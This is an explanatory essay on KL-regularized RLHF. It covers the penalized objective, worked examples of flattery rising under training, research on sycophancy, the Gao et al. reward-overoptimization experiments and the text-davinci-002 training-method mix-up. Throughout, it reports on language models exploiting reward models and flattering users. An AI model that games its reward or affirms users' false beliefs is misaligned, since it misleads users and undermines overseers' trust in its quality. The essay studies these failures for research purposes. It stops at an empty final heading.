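# Why production assistant pipelines are a poor test of KL-regularized RLHF

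## KL budgets and the claims made about them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and answers by sampling from that distribution. RLHF shifts probability toward the responses people prefer, often with a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Researchers disagree about how well that penalty prevents a model from earning high scores with bad answers, and both sides cite the behavior of commercial chat assistants.

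*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-step recipe, as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. In the second, the SFT model produces several responses to each of many prompts, contractors rank them, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the rankings. The reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one response to the other. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. In the third step, a reinforcement learning algorithm draws responses from the model being trained, scores them with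 the reward model instead of human raters, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

A reward model learns from a limited sample of responses, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike that sample. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), whose method InstructGPT follows, therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty was meant to keep the trained model in the range where the reward model's scores were valid, and to preserve variety. In their style tasks, raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) add that there would be a reason for the penalty even with a flawless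 reward, because a model trained on reward alone does best by always giving the single highest-scoring response.

With the penalty, training maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, r is the reward, and π_ref is the reference model, the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance, often the SFT model. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

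KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)], with responses y drawn from π

KL divergence is measured here in nats. A response contributes one nat if the trained model makes it e (about 2.7) times as likely as the reference model does, and about ten nats if it is 22,000 times as likely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the divergence grows large when the trained model puts substantial probability where the reference puts little.

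The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*. This optimum is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

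### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user shares a poem and asks for an opinion, and the model can give only a flattering answer or an honest one. The reference model flatters 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for honesty, and β is 0.5. The flattering answer then has weight 0.10 × e², about 0.74, against 0.90 for the honest one, so its share rises to about 45%. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.45·log(0.45/0.10) + 0.55·log(0.55/0.90), or about 0.41 nats. If the developers double every reward and keep β at 0.5, the flattering share rises to about 86% and the KL divergence to about 1.58 nats.

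| Reward gap | β | Flattering share | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 12% | 0.002 nats |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 2 | 0.5 | 86% | 1.58 nats |
| Flattery every time | none | 100% | 2.30 nats |

A KL budget is the amount of divergence from a stated reference that training may reach or does reach. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence, not a budget, and the divergence it leads to depends on the size of the rewards. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula for the optimal policy, so "β = 0.5" means little without the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1 to keep the scale consistent.

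Even a fixed scale does not determine the distance, because a real training run only approximates the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they instead set a target KL and used a controller that raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL term.

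The table also shows that one behavior can change a lot with little divergence. Making a response certain when its reference probability was p requires log(1/p), so flattering every time requires 2.30 nats. By the same rule, KL limits behaviors that the reference almost never produces much more tightly. If gibberish has a reference probability of one in a billion, making it certain requires 20.7 nats, and the 0.41 nats that raised flattery from 10% to 45% could raise gibberish to about 2.5% at most.

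Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested what a model can do under a hard cap on KL divergence. They had first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but once the model found a high-reward strategy the penalty became "swamped and ignored", and a heavier penalty kept training from getting started. So they built a network whose total KL over a conversation could not exceed a set number. The trained model played a teacher, the open language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher for positive replies from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student replied with silence. With a cap of 10 nats, it did this part of the time. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. After that,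 the reference model was also likely to continue with silence, so further empty turns added almost no KL. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons.

This experiment used a crude reward, and its reference was a raw pretrained model with no SFT. The result shows what a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats can permit, but it is weaker evidence about what a typical RLHF run does with the same budget.

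### What the average hides

In real training, developers track KL as an average over many prompts. If flattery rises from 10% to 86% on the one prompt in a hundred where users share their own writing, and nothing changes elsewhere, the average is 0.016 nats, which would be easy to overlook on a training chart. But a harmless new habit, such as opening every answer with a heading, can add several nats to the average if the reference model rarely did it.

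Some developers state KL per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), while others state it per response. At 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token response has a total KL of 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues recommend thinking in totals, because switching into a different mode can add KL once, early on, after which staying there adds little. When they lengthened the conversation and held the total budget fixed, the per-token KL fell, yet empty replies became more frequent under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat one.

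### Too much optimization, or the wrong reward

Two different faults can produce a flattering assistant, and a KL budget does different things to each.

Overoptimization means raising the reward model's score past the point where the quality it is meant to measure begins to fall. Lambert's textbook distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. An overoptimized model has improved at earning reward, but the reward no longer tracks what people wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality rises, peaks and then declines as KL distance grows, so a developer who can find the peak can stop there.

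If raters prefer flattery, a reward model that accurately captures their preferences will score flattery above honesty. The share of honest answers then falls from the first step of training, without rising to a peak first. In the example, flattery still rises from 10% to 12% under a heavy penalty of β = 5. A tight KL budget limits the damage, but no KL distance above zero makes the answers more honest than the reference model's.

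Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. If p is the share of agreeing responses in the reference, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses, then at the optimum the agreeing share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

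In the poem example this is 0.09 × (7.39 − 1) / 1.64, or 0.35, which is the rise from 10% to 45%. Under a strong penalty, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little to amplify where the reference model almost never agrees with a falsehood.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards tilt this way, using factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a mistake. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on those where it favored correction.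 Because every prompt contained a planted mistake, the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, but they do suggest that wrongly ordered rewards are common enough to take seriously. Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also found that people and reward models sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In a forum post about the paper, the researchers concede that factors other than human feedback also seem to contribute to sycophancy.

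The two faults can occur together in a single prompt. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which corrections score higher on average but a few agreeing responses score extremely high. Light optimization then reduces sycophancy and heavy optimization increases it, which is overoptimization in the strict sense. Someone who sees only the final flattering answer cannot tell whether sycophancy fell before it rose or increased throughout optimization.

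### Two claims about deployed assistants

Defenders of KL budgets hold that a modest budget, combined with early stopping, makes reward exploitation a secondary concern. They rely partly on the mathematics above. Cohen and colleagues, who criticize the method, grant that it keeps very unlikely outcomes unlikely when the reference can be trusted. Defenders also cite experiments. Gao and colleagues found that true quality depended only on the KL distance reached and that the penalty acted much like early stopping, although they warn that this may be sensitive to training settings. According to Lambert's textbook, however, a higher penalty reduces overoptimization even at the same distance. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), runs that stopped when a detector flagged reward hacking beat runs with an ordinary reward model, with or without a KL penalty. *Learning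 a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model but became unnecessary once the researchers retrained the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar responses.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, the optimum under a KL penalty has higher true quality than the reference. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that enormous values are less rare, a model can get unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, yet be no better in true quality. The top scores of two open reward models looked consistent with light-tailed errors. Independence is harder to assume, since raters who like flattery produce an error that rises exactly when honesty falls.

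Critics respond by pointing to the assistants people use, which flatter users and pad their answers. They conclude that the KL penalty did not prevent reward exploitation. They can cite Lambert's *Lecture 9*, which treats the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the drift toward long answers as overoptimization and describes the KL penalty as the main tool against it in practice.

Laboratory results give the critics some support. *ODIN* (2024) found that a larger β limited the growth in length, but the model's win score got worse. Rafailov and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues from theory that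 the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization when training uses a fixed set of preference data. *ARMOR* (2026) raised β as high as 1.0 in continued reinforcement learning and found that the penalty could not keep training stable while the model improved. These settings differ from one another and from the classic recipe, so the results are stronger evidence against KL as a general remedy than against any particular budget.

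Defenders and critics are partly arguing about different things. A defender can say that raters liked flattery, that the reward model captured this preference accurately, and that the KL budget limited how far the assistant went. A critic can reply that flattery is the most familiar failure, and a safeguard that allows it has not made it a secondary problem. The rarity of gibberish doesn't settle the dispute in the defenders' favor, because the same small budget can suppress gibberish and still leave plenty of room for flattery.

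Both arguments also rely on the assumption that a KL budget shaped the assistant in question. A deployed assistant comes out of a production pipeline of data, training, merging, selection and prompting, in which the penalized step may be only one stage or may be missing. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists 2026 recipes that use no KL penalty toward a reference model, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he wrote that the GPT-4o episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem". It is therefore unclear whether we can decide between the two claims from the behavior of a finished assistant.

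## A controlled experiment with a measured KL distance

To test a claim about a KL budget, a researcher needs to know the reference model, the trained model's KL distance from it, and the trained model's quality by some measure other than the reward used in training. Companies that release assistants seldom publish all three. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 OpenAI study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, included all three in one experiment, and researchers still copy its design.

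### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because the differences are small and the raters have to judge responses at many points along a training run. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model from the InstructGPT project that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They called it the gold reward model and defined its score as the truth. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and learned from the gold model's labels just as an ordinary reward model learns from human raters' choices.

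The researchers started with GPT-3 models of 1.2 or 6 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT on InstructGPT's human-written examples. They optimized for the proxy score either by training the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or by leaving it unchanged and using best-of-n sampling. As they did so, they recorded the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the SFT model, which served as the reference.

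No merging, further training or system prompt came afterwards, so the gold score and the KL distance describe the same model. Nearly all the PPO runs used a KL coefficient of zero, so the experiment mainly tests KL distance, and only a small part tests the KL penalty.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

For best-of-n sampling, the researchers calculated the distance with a formula that was already in common use:

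KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, rank the reference model's possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the probability that a random response scores lower than a given one. For a single random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected responses, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which doesn't depend on the size or quality of the rewards.

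By this formula, choosing the best of 16 responses moves the model about 1.8 nats, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Even 1.8 nats reflects strong selection. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the selected response can beat a fresh response from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, according to the reward used to select it. For n = 16 that limit is 94%, and best-of-n comes close to it when ties are rare.

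Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL formula is only an upper bound. It is exact when the possible responses form a continuum, so that no two draws are the same. But if a prompt has two equally likely answers and one has a higher reward, best-of-n soon returns that answer almost every time as n grows. The KL divergence then levels off at log 2, while the formula's value keeps rising.

| n | Formula | Exact KL with two equally likely answers |
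|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0.13 nats |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.46 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.00 nats | 0.69 nats |

If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL distance by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. Every response must be much rarer than one in 480 for n = 16, and much rarer than one in 7 billion for n = 60,000. Long answers are usually that improbable, but short factual ones are not. When Beirami and colleagues asked a model for the capital of France, the formula was already well above the true distance at n = 20. The best-of-n distances in the OpenAI experiment are therefore upper bounds, and the real distances may be much smaller on prompts with short answers.

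### The two curves

The gold score rose at first and later fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each, using d = √KL as the measure of distance:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the SFT model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. The paper writes them as α and β, but its β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

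The coefficient a describes how quickly the gold score rises at first. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score because some responses score well with the proxy only by luck. In the simplest case, the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality, so this kind of noise slows improvement but can't make quality fall.

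The coefficient b describes the later decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to the trained model producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. (This second curve can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

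The best KL budget depends on the reward model. Take a made-up example with a = 1 and b = 0.25. Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats with a gain of one standard deviation, and the gain falls to zero by 16 nats. If a better reward model halves b, the peak moves to 16 nats, and the gain there is two standard deviations.

The fitted coefficients did vary in this way. As the proxies grew, b fell smoothly under both methods, while the coefficient a hardly changed under reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, a KL distance of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

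The size of the model being trained mattered less. With the same proxy, the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL distance, although the larger one started out better and gained less.

More comparisons also improved the proxies. Below about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance, and repeating the same data did not help. But Gao and colleagues found no neat rule linking the amount of data to the coefficients. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model in which quality is normally distributed, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

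√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further divergence cannot raise that limit and risks overoptimization. A developer should therefore increase the budget only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, adds about 6.2 nats to log M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of this rule about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score followed √log M closely, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted responses from a pool of 8,192 per prompt rather than training a model against the proxies. The pool size limits best-of-n to a KL distance of about 8 nats. The result supports tying a KL budget to the amount of preference data, but it doesn't show what the budget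 should be for a PPO run.

### Why nats do not compare across methods

In the OpenAI experiment, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and more KL to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

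The reweighted reference model that solves the penalized objective reaches any given average proxy score with the least possible KL. In Beirami and colleagues' small examples, best-of-n came close to that optimum. Much of PPO's extra KL must therefore have come from changes that were not needed to reach its proxy score.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" between algorithms. At 10 nats, best-of-n might be well past its peak gold score while PPO is still well short of its own. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although PPO still reached a higher peak.

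They give two reasons why KL is a poor measure of optimization. One is that a model can change in ways that affect neither reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an extreme example. They searched for strings that an open reward model, Starling 7B, would score highly. Suppose a model behaved like Meta's Llama 2 chat model 99% of the time and produced the best string they found the other 1%. Its KL distance from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats, because the Llama model would almost never write that string, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher.

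The other reason is that a small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal, as in the poem example. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, studies such changes in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. In one trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, the next-token probabilities were almost the same as the original model's at more than 98% of positions. The researchers then let the original model write solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, just under 4%, raised accuracy on a competition exam from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. In the opposite experiment, inserting about 29 tokens from the original model eliminated the trained model's advantage.

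These results do not show that the total KL was small. *Sparse but Critical* measures a different divergence, which cannot exceed log 2 at any token. If each of the 38 replacements contributed one nat of KL, the total would be 38 nats, although the average over a solution of about 1,000 tokens would be only 0.04 nats per token.

Even with a single training method, the same KL distance can affect models differently. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to write summaries. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many responses, and tracked the KL divergence from the SFT model. At a low learning rate, the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models moved steadily away from the SFT model without harm. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized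 severely at similar KL values and did no better than its SFT version.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a workable KL budget depends on the model. They ran each configuration with only one random seed, so some of the odd pattern across sizes may be chance. These runs also had no KL penalty, so they provide little evidence about the penalty itself. With a penalty, the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably at a higher learning rate.

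Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that two model sizes peaked at almost the same KL, but they used the same proxy reward model for both sizes. Çağatan and Akgün built their reward models from SFT models, so the reward model may have changed along with the size of the model being trained.

### What the KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues compared the KL penalty with early stopping in one set of PPO runs, where the trained model and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. A larger penalty coefficient only made the model settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL distance.

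The penalty did raise the proxy score at any given KL distance, probably because it discourages changes that earn no reward, so the model gains more proxy score per nat. The gold score did not improve, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and true quality.

The researchers mostly used PPO's default settings and acknowledge that other settings might give different trends. PPO itself limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version, which slows the growth of KL from the original model even when the KL penalty coefficient is zero. This built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers say they do not know why.

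Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single proxy, the KL penalty alone eliminated overoptimization at a coefficient of 0.2, but it considerably limited the gold score. They then trained five proxies and used either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a deduction for disagreement. With these more conservative rewards, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of quality. The strength of the penalty a developer needs therefore depends on how easy the reward is to exploit.

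The KL distances in this study are hard to compare with those in others. Coste and colleagues plotted PPO runs up to a KL of 150, while their best-of-n runs ended at 8.4 nats. Part of the difference comes from the algorithms and part from the calculation. KL is defined as the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities. Estimates of that average from samples are noisy and can even be negative, so Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of the log ratio instead. The two methods agree reasonably well when the models are close, but not when they are far apart. If both are applied to whole responses and every response has a log ratio of 20, the ordinary average is 20 nats and the squared version is 200. Anyone who compares two published KL values has to check how the researchers estimated them.

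### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model in the OpenAI experiment was a much more consistent judge than people are. It always chose the response with the higher score, whereas human raters in comparable projects typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. Later studies added noise to the labels. Coste and colleagues still found overoptimization when some of their data was mislabeled. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, and the relation between data and peak quality still held, with a slightly looser fit.

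Other simplifications are harder to remove. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that a human rater would not make. The experiment would then understate how much a model can exploit a reward learned from people. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and caution that the curves may not hold for models that can. They calculated how the reinforcement learning curve would extend to repeated rounds of feedback but did not run those rounds.

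The experiment's most important omission is the gap between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. Raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked for, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score that appearance highly. The experiment could not detect this error because it defined quality as the gold score.

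One of the paper's examples shows the problem. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct and received a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, so by the experiment's definition the response had improved. Gao and colleagues point out that scores on single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias in the gold model's scores.

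Flattery could be such a preference, and this kind of error in the reward cannot show up in the rise and fall of the gold score. Even if training stopped at the peak of the curve, the model could already be less honest than the SFT model it started from.

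## InstructGPT in 2022: a published KL setting and a different deployed method

Unlike the gold-model experiment, the InstructGPT project had human raters, and its researchers used them to compare several strengths of the KL penalty. The InstructGPT models OpenAI offered to customers were trained differently. Many people assumed the training was the same, and for most of 2022 hardly anyone outside the company noticed the difference.

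### A sweep of the coefficient, rated by people

For their main models, Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference and added a term to the penalized objective that rewarded the model for giving high probability to pretraining text. They added this term because models trained without it did worse on public tests such as reading comprehension.

With this term in place, the researchers varied the KL coefficient β, and contractors rated the responses on a seven-point scale. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers used 0.02 for their main models.

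This is good evidence that the penalty helped, because human raters judged the responses worse without it, even though the pretraining term still pulled the model toward ordinary text. But the sweep does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only made a run settle earlier on the same curve, so a run with β = 0 might have earned good ratings if the researchers had stopped it sooner.

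The sweep also compares ratings with the coefficient, not with the KL distance each model reached. In the poem example, suppose flattery scores only 0.1 higher than honesty, which means raters prefer it 52.5% of the time. The flattering share rises from 10% to 10.5% at β = 2, to 94% at β = 0.02, and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.01. The two best-rated settings would therefore allow almost complete flattery on this prompt. The pretraining term would change these shares somewhat, and a real run would stop short of them.

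In a second sweep, the researchers dropped the pretraining term, switched the reference to the original GPT-3 model, and raised β as high as 2.0 in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The stronger penalty did not restore the lost test performance, and the largest coefficients sharply reduced the reward. Anyone who cites the poor result at β = 2 therefore needs to specify the reference model and the measure of quality.

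Ouyang and colleagues also used contractors' ratings to choose the final models, training versions at several learning rates and keeping the ones rated highest. This selection favors whatever raters happen to like, and the KL penalty does not apply to it.

### What OpenAI served to customers

In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. It called RLHF the "core technique". In a footnote, it said that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe later.

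OpenAI described the deployed method about ten months later, in an online index of models that it has since taken down. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for two of them. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that contractors had rated 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Only text-davinci-003, which came out that November, used PPO with a reward model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) adds that text-davinci-001 was also a FeedME model, and that text-davinci-002 had a new base model, code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of source code.

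| Model | Built on | Training method | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT in the paper | GPT-3 | SFT, then PPO with pretraining text | β = 0.02, measured from the SFT model |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME | None described |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | None described |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 series | PPO with a reward model | Coefficient not stated |

FeedME can change a model in much the same way as RLHF. Suppose a model π₀ writes the samples, and a response y has probability a(y) of receiving the top rating. The responses that pass then follow the distribution

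π(y) = π₀(y)·a(y) / A

where A is the share of all samples that pass. This is the same formula as the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, with a(y) in place of exp(r/β). Because a(y) can't exceed 1, no response becomes more than 1/A times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from π₀ is at most log(1/A). If one sample in twenty earned a 7, a model that imitated the survivors perfectly would be at most 3 nats from the model that wrote them.

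A model can therefore stay close to an earlier model without any penalty in training. The distances for text-davinci-002 could have been much larger than in this example, since OpenAI also trained it on human demonstrations and started from a different base.

### How text-davinci-002 became an example of RLHF

Shortly before OpenAI published the index, a researcher posted a long collection of strange outputs from text-davinci-002 under a title that attributed them to RLHF. The researcher called the pattern mode collapse, where a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs even though many would be reasonable.

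When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favored 97, while the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. A story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot kept ending with the lawyer walking out. The model often answered the question "Are bugs real?" by saying that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the words in that reply a probability above 99%. Raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities, made the output nonsensical before it became varied.

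Some of the examples were less extreme than they looked. A reader checked the question about bugs and found that the model had a 38% chance of opening with "Yes" and a 36% chance of opening with the first word of the evasive reply. When the prompt asked for a clear and concise answer, the model gave a straightforward one more than 95% of the time.

The attribution to RLHF seemed reasonable. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of real text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finding responses that score well, and RLHF had narrowed models' output in some cases. An OpenAI summarization model that had overoptimized its reward model summarized nearly every post using the same template, with the same misspellings. OpenAI's terminology also contributed to the mistake, since its documentation listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model and its paper described InstructGPT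 models as products of RLHF.

The researcher discussed these behaviors as effects of RLHF with dozens of people over several months, and nobody objected. Other writers made the same assumption. When informed sources pointed out the error, the researcher removed RLHF from the title, put a correction at the top, and published a separate notice for people who had read the original. The researcher admitted in the correction that the outputs had strengthened the belief, because RLHF seemed to explain them so well.

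The evasive answers show why the outputs were a poor guide to the training method. Ouyang and colleagues found the same habit in their largest PPO-trained model. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it began, "There is no clear answer to this question". They suspected this was partly because they had instructed contractors to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned to favor hedging as a result. The deployed models learned from the same human feedback. Contractors who liked hedged answers could pass that preference on through a reward model or by giving those answers a 7.

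### A comparison of entropy

A follow-up post tested the original claim on three related models: code-davinci-002, the FeedME model text-davinci-002, and the PPO model text-davinci-003. It compared the entropy of their answers, meaning how widely each model spread its probability. (The first version of the post used the original GPT-3 as the base model, until readers pointed out that text-davinci-002 and 003 had a different one.)

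The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the only one of the three models that OpenAI had described as trained with RLHF. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two fine-tuned models. Even the original GPT-3, with no fine-tuning, ended the lawyer story with someone leaving in six of ten attempts, but those attempts used a low temperature, which makes any model more repetitive.

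The follow-up then suggested that the KL penalty had protected text-davinci-003 from collapse, because a KL penalty limits how far entropy can fall, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such limit.

The KL penalty only loosely limits this kind of narrowing. If a model starts out choosing evenly among 101 integers, switching to 97 every time requires a KL of log 101, or about 4.6 nats, and choosing 97 half the time requires about 1.6. As with flattery on a rare prompt, either change would barely affect the average KL. If OpenAI followed its published recipe, the penalty also measured distance from an SFT model, so it would have preserved any narrowness that SFT had already introduced.

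A KL penalty can even be part of a process that reduces variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works out what happens when people disagree about two responses. If a share p of them prefer the first, the optimal policy under RLHF or DPO multiplies the reference model's odds in its favor by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference model uses two synonyms equally often and 60% of raters prefer one of them, a model trained with β = 0.1 uses the preferred word about 98% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning does not always make a model's output less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models started out more varied than the target text and others less varied, and fine-tuning could bring either kind closer to it.

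The follow-up's measure, the entropy of the next word, can also miss a lack of variety between poems, because a model may have many ways to phrase each line and still write the same kind of poem. People who wrote poetry with these models reported that text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 and kept writing cheerful rhymed verse whatever they requested.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured both kinds of variety in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage, using 16 answers to each prompt. In one line of these models, the variety of wording in creative writing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final version on the paper's scale, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only the wording would have suggested that training made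 the stories more diverse.

### Could RLHF have shaped the model indirectly?

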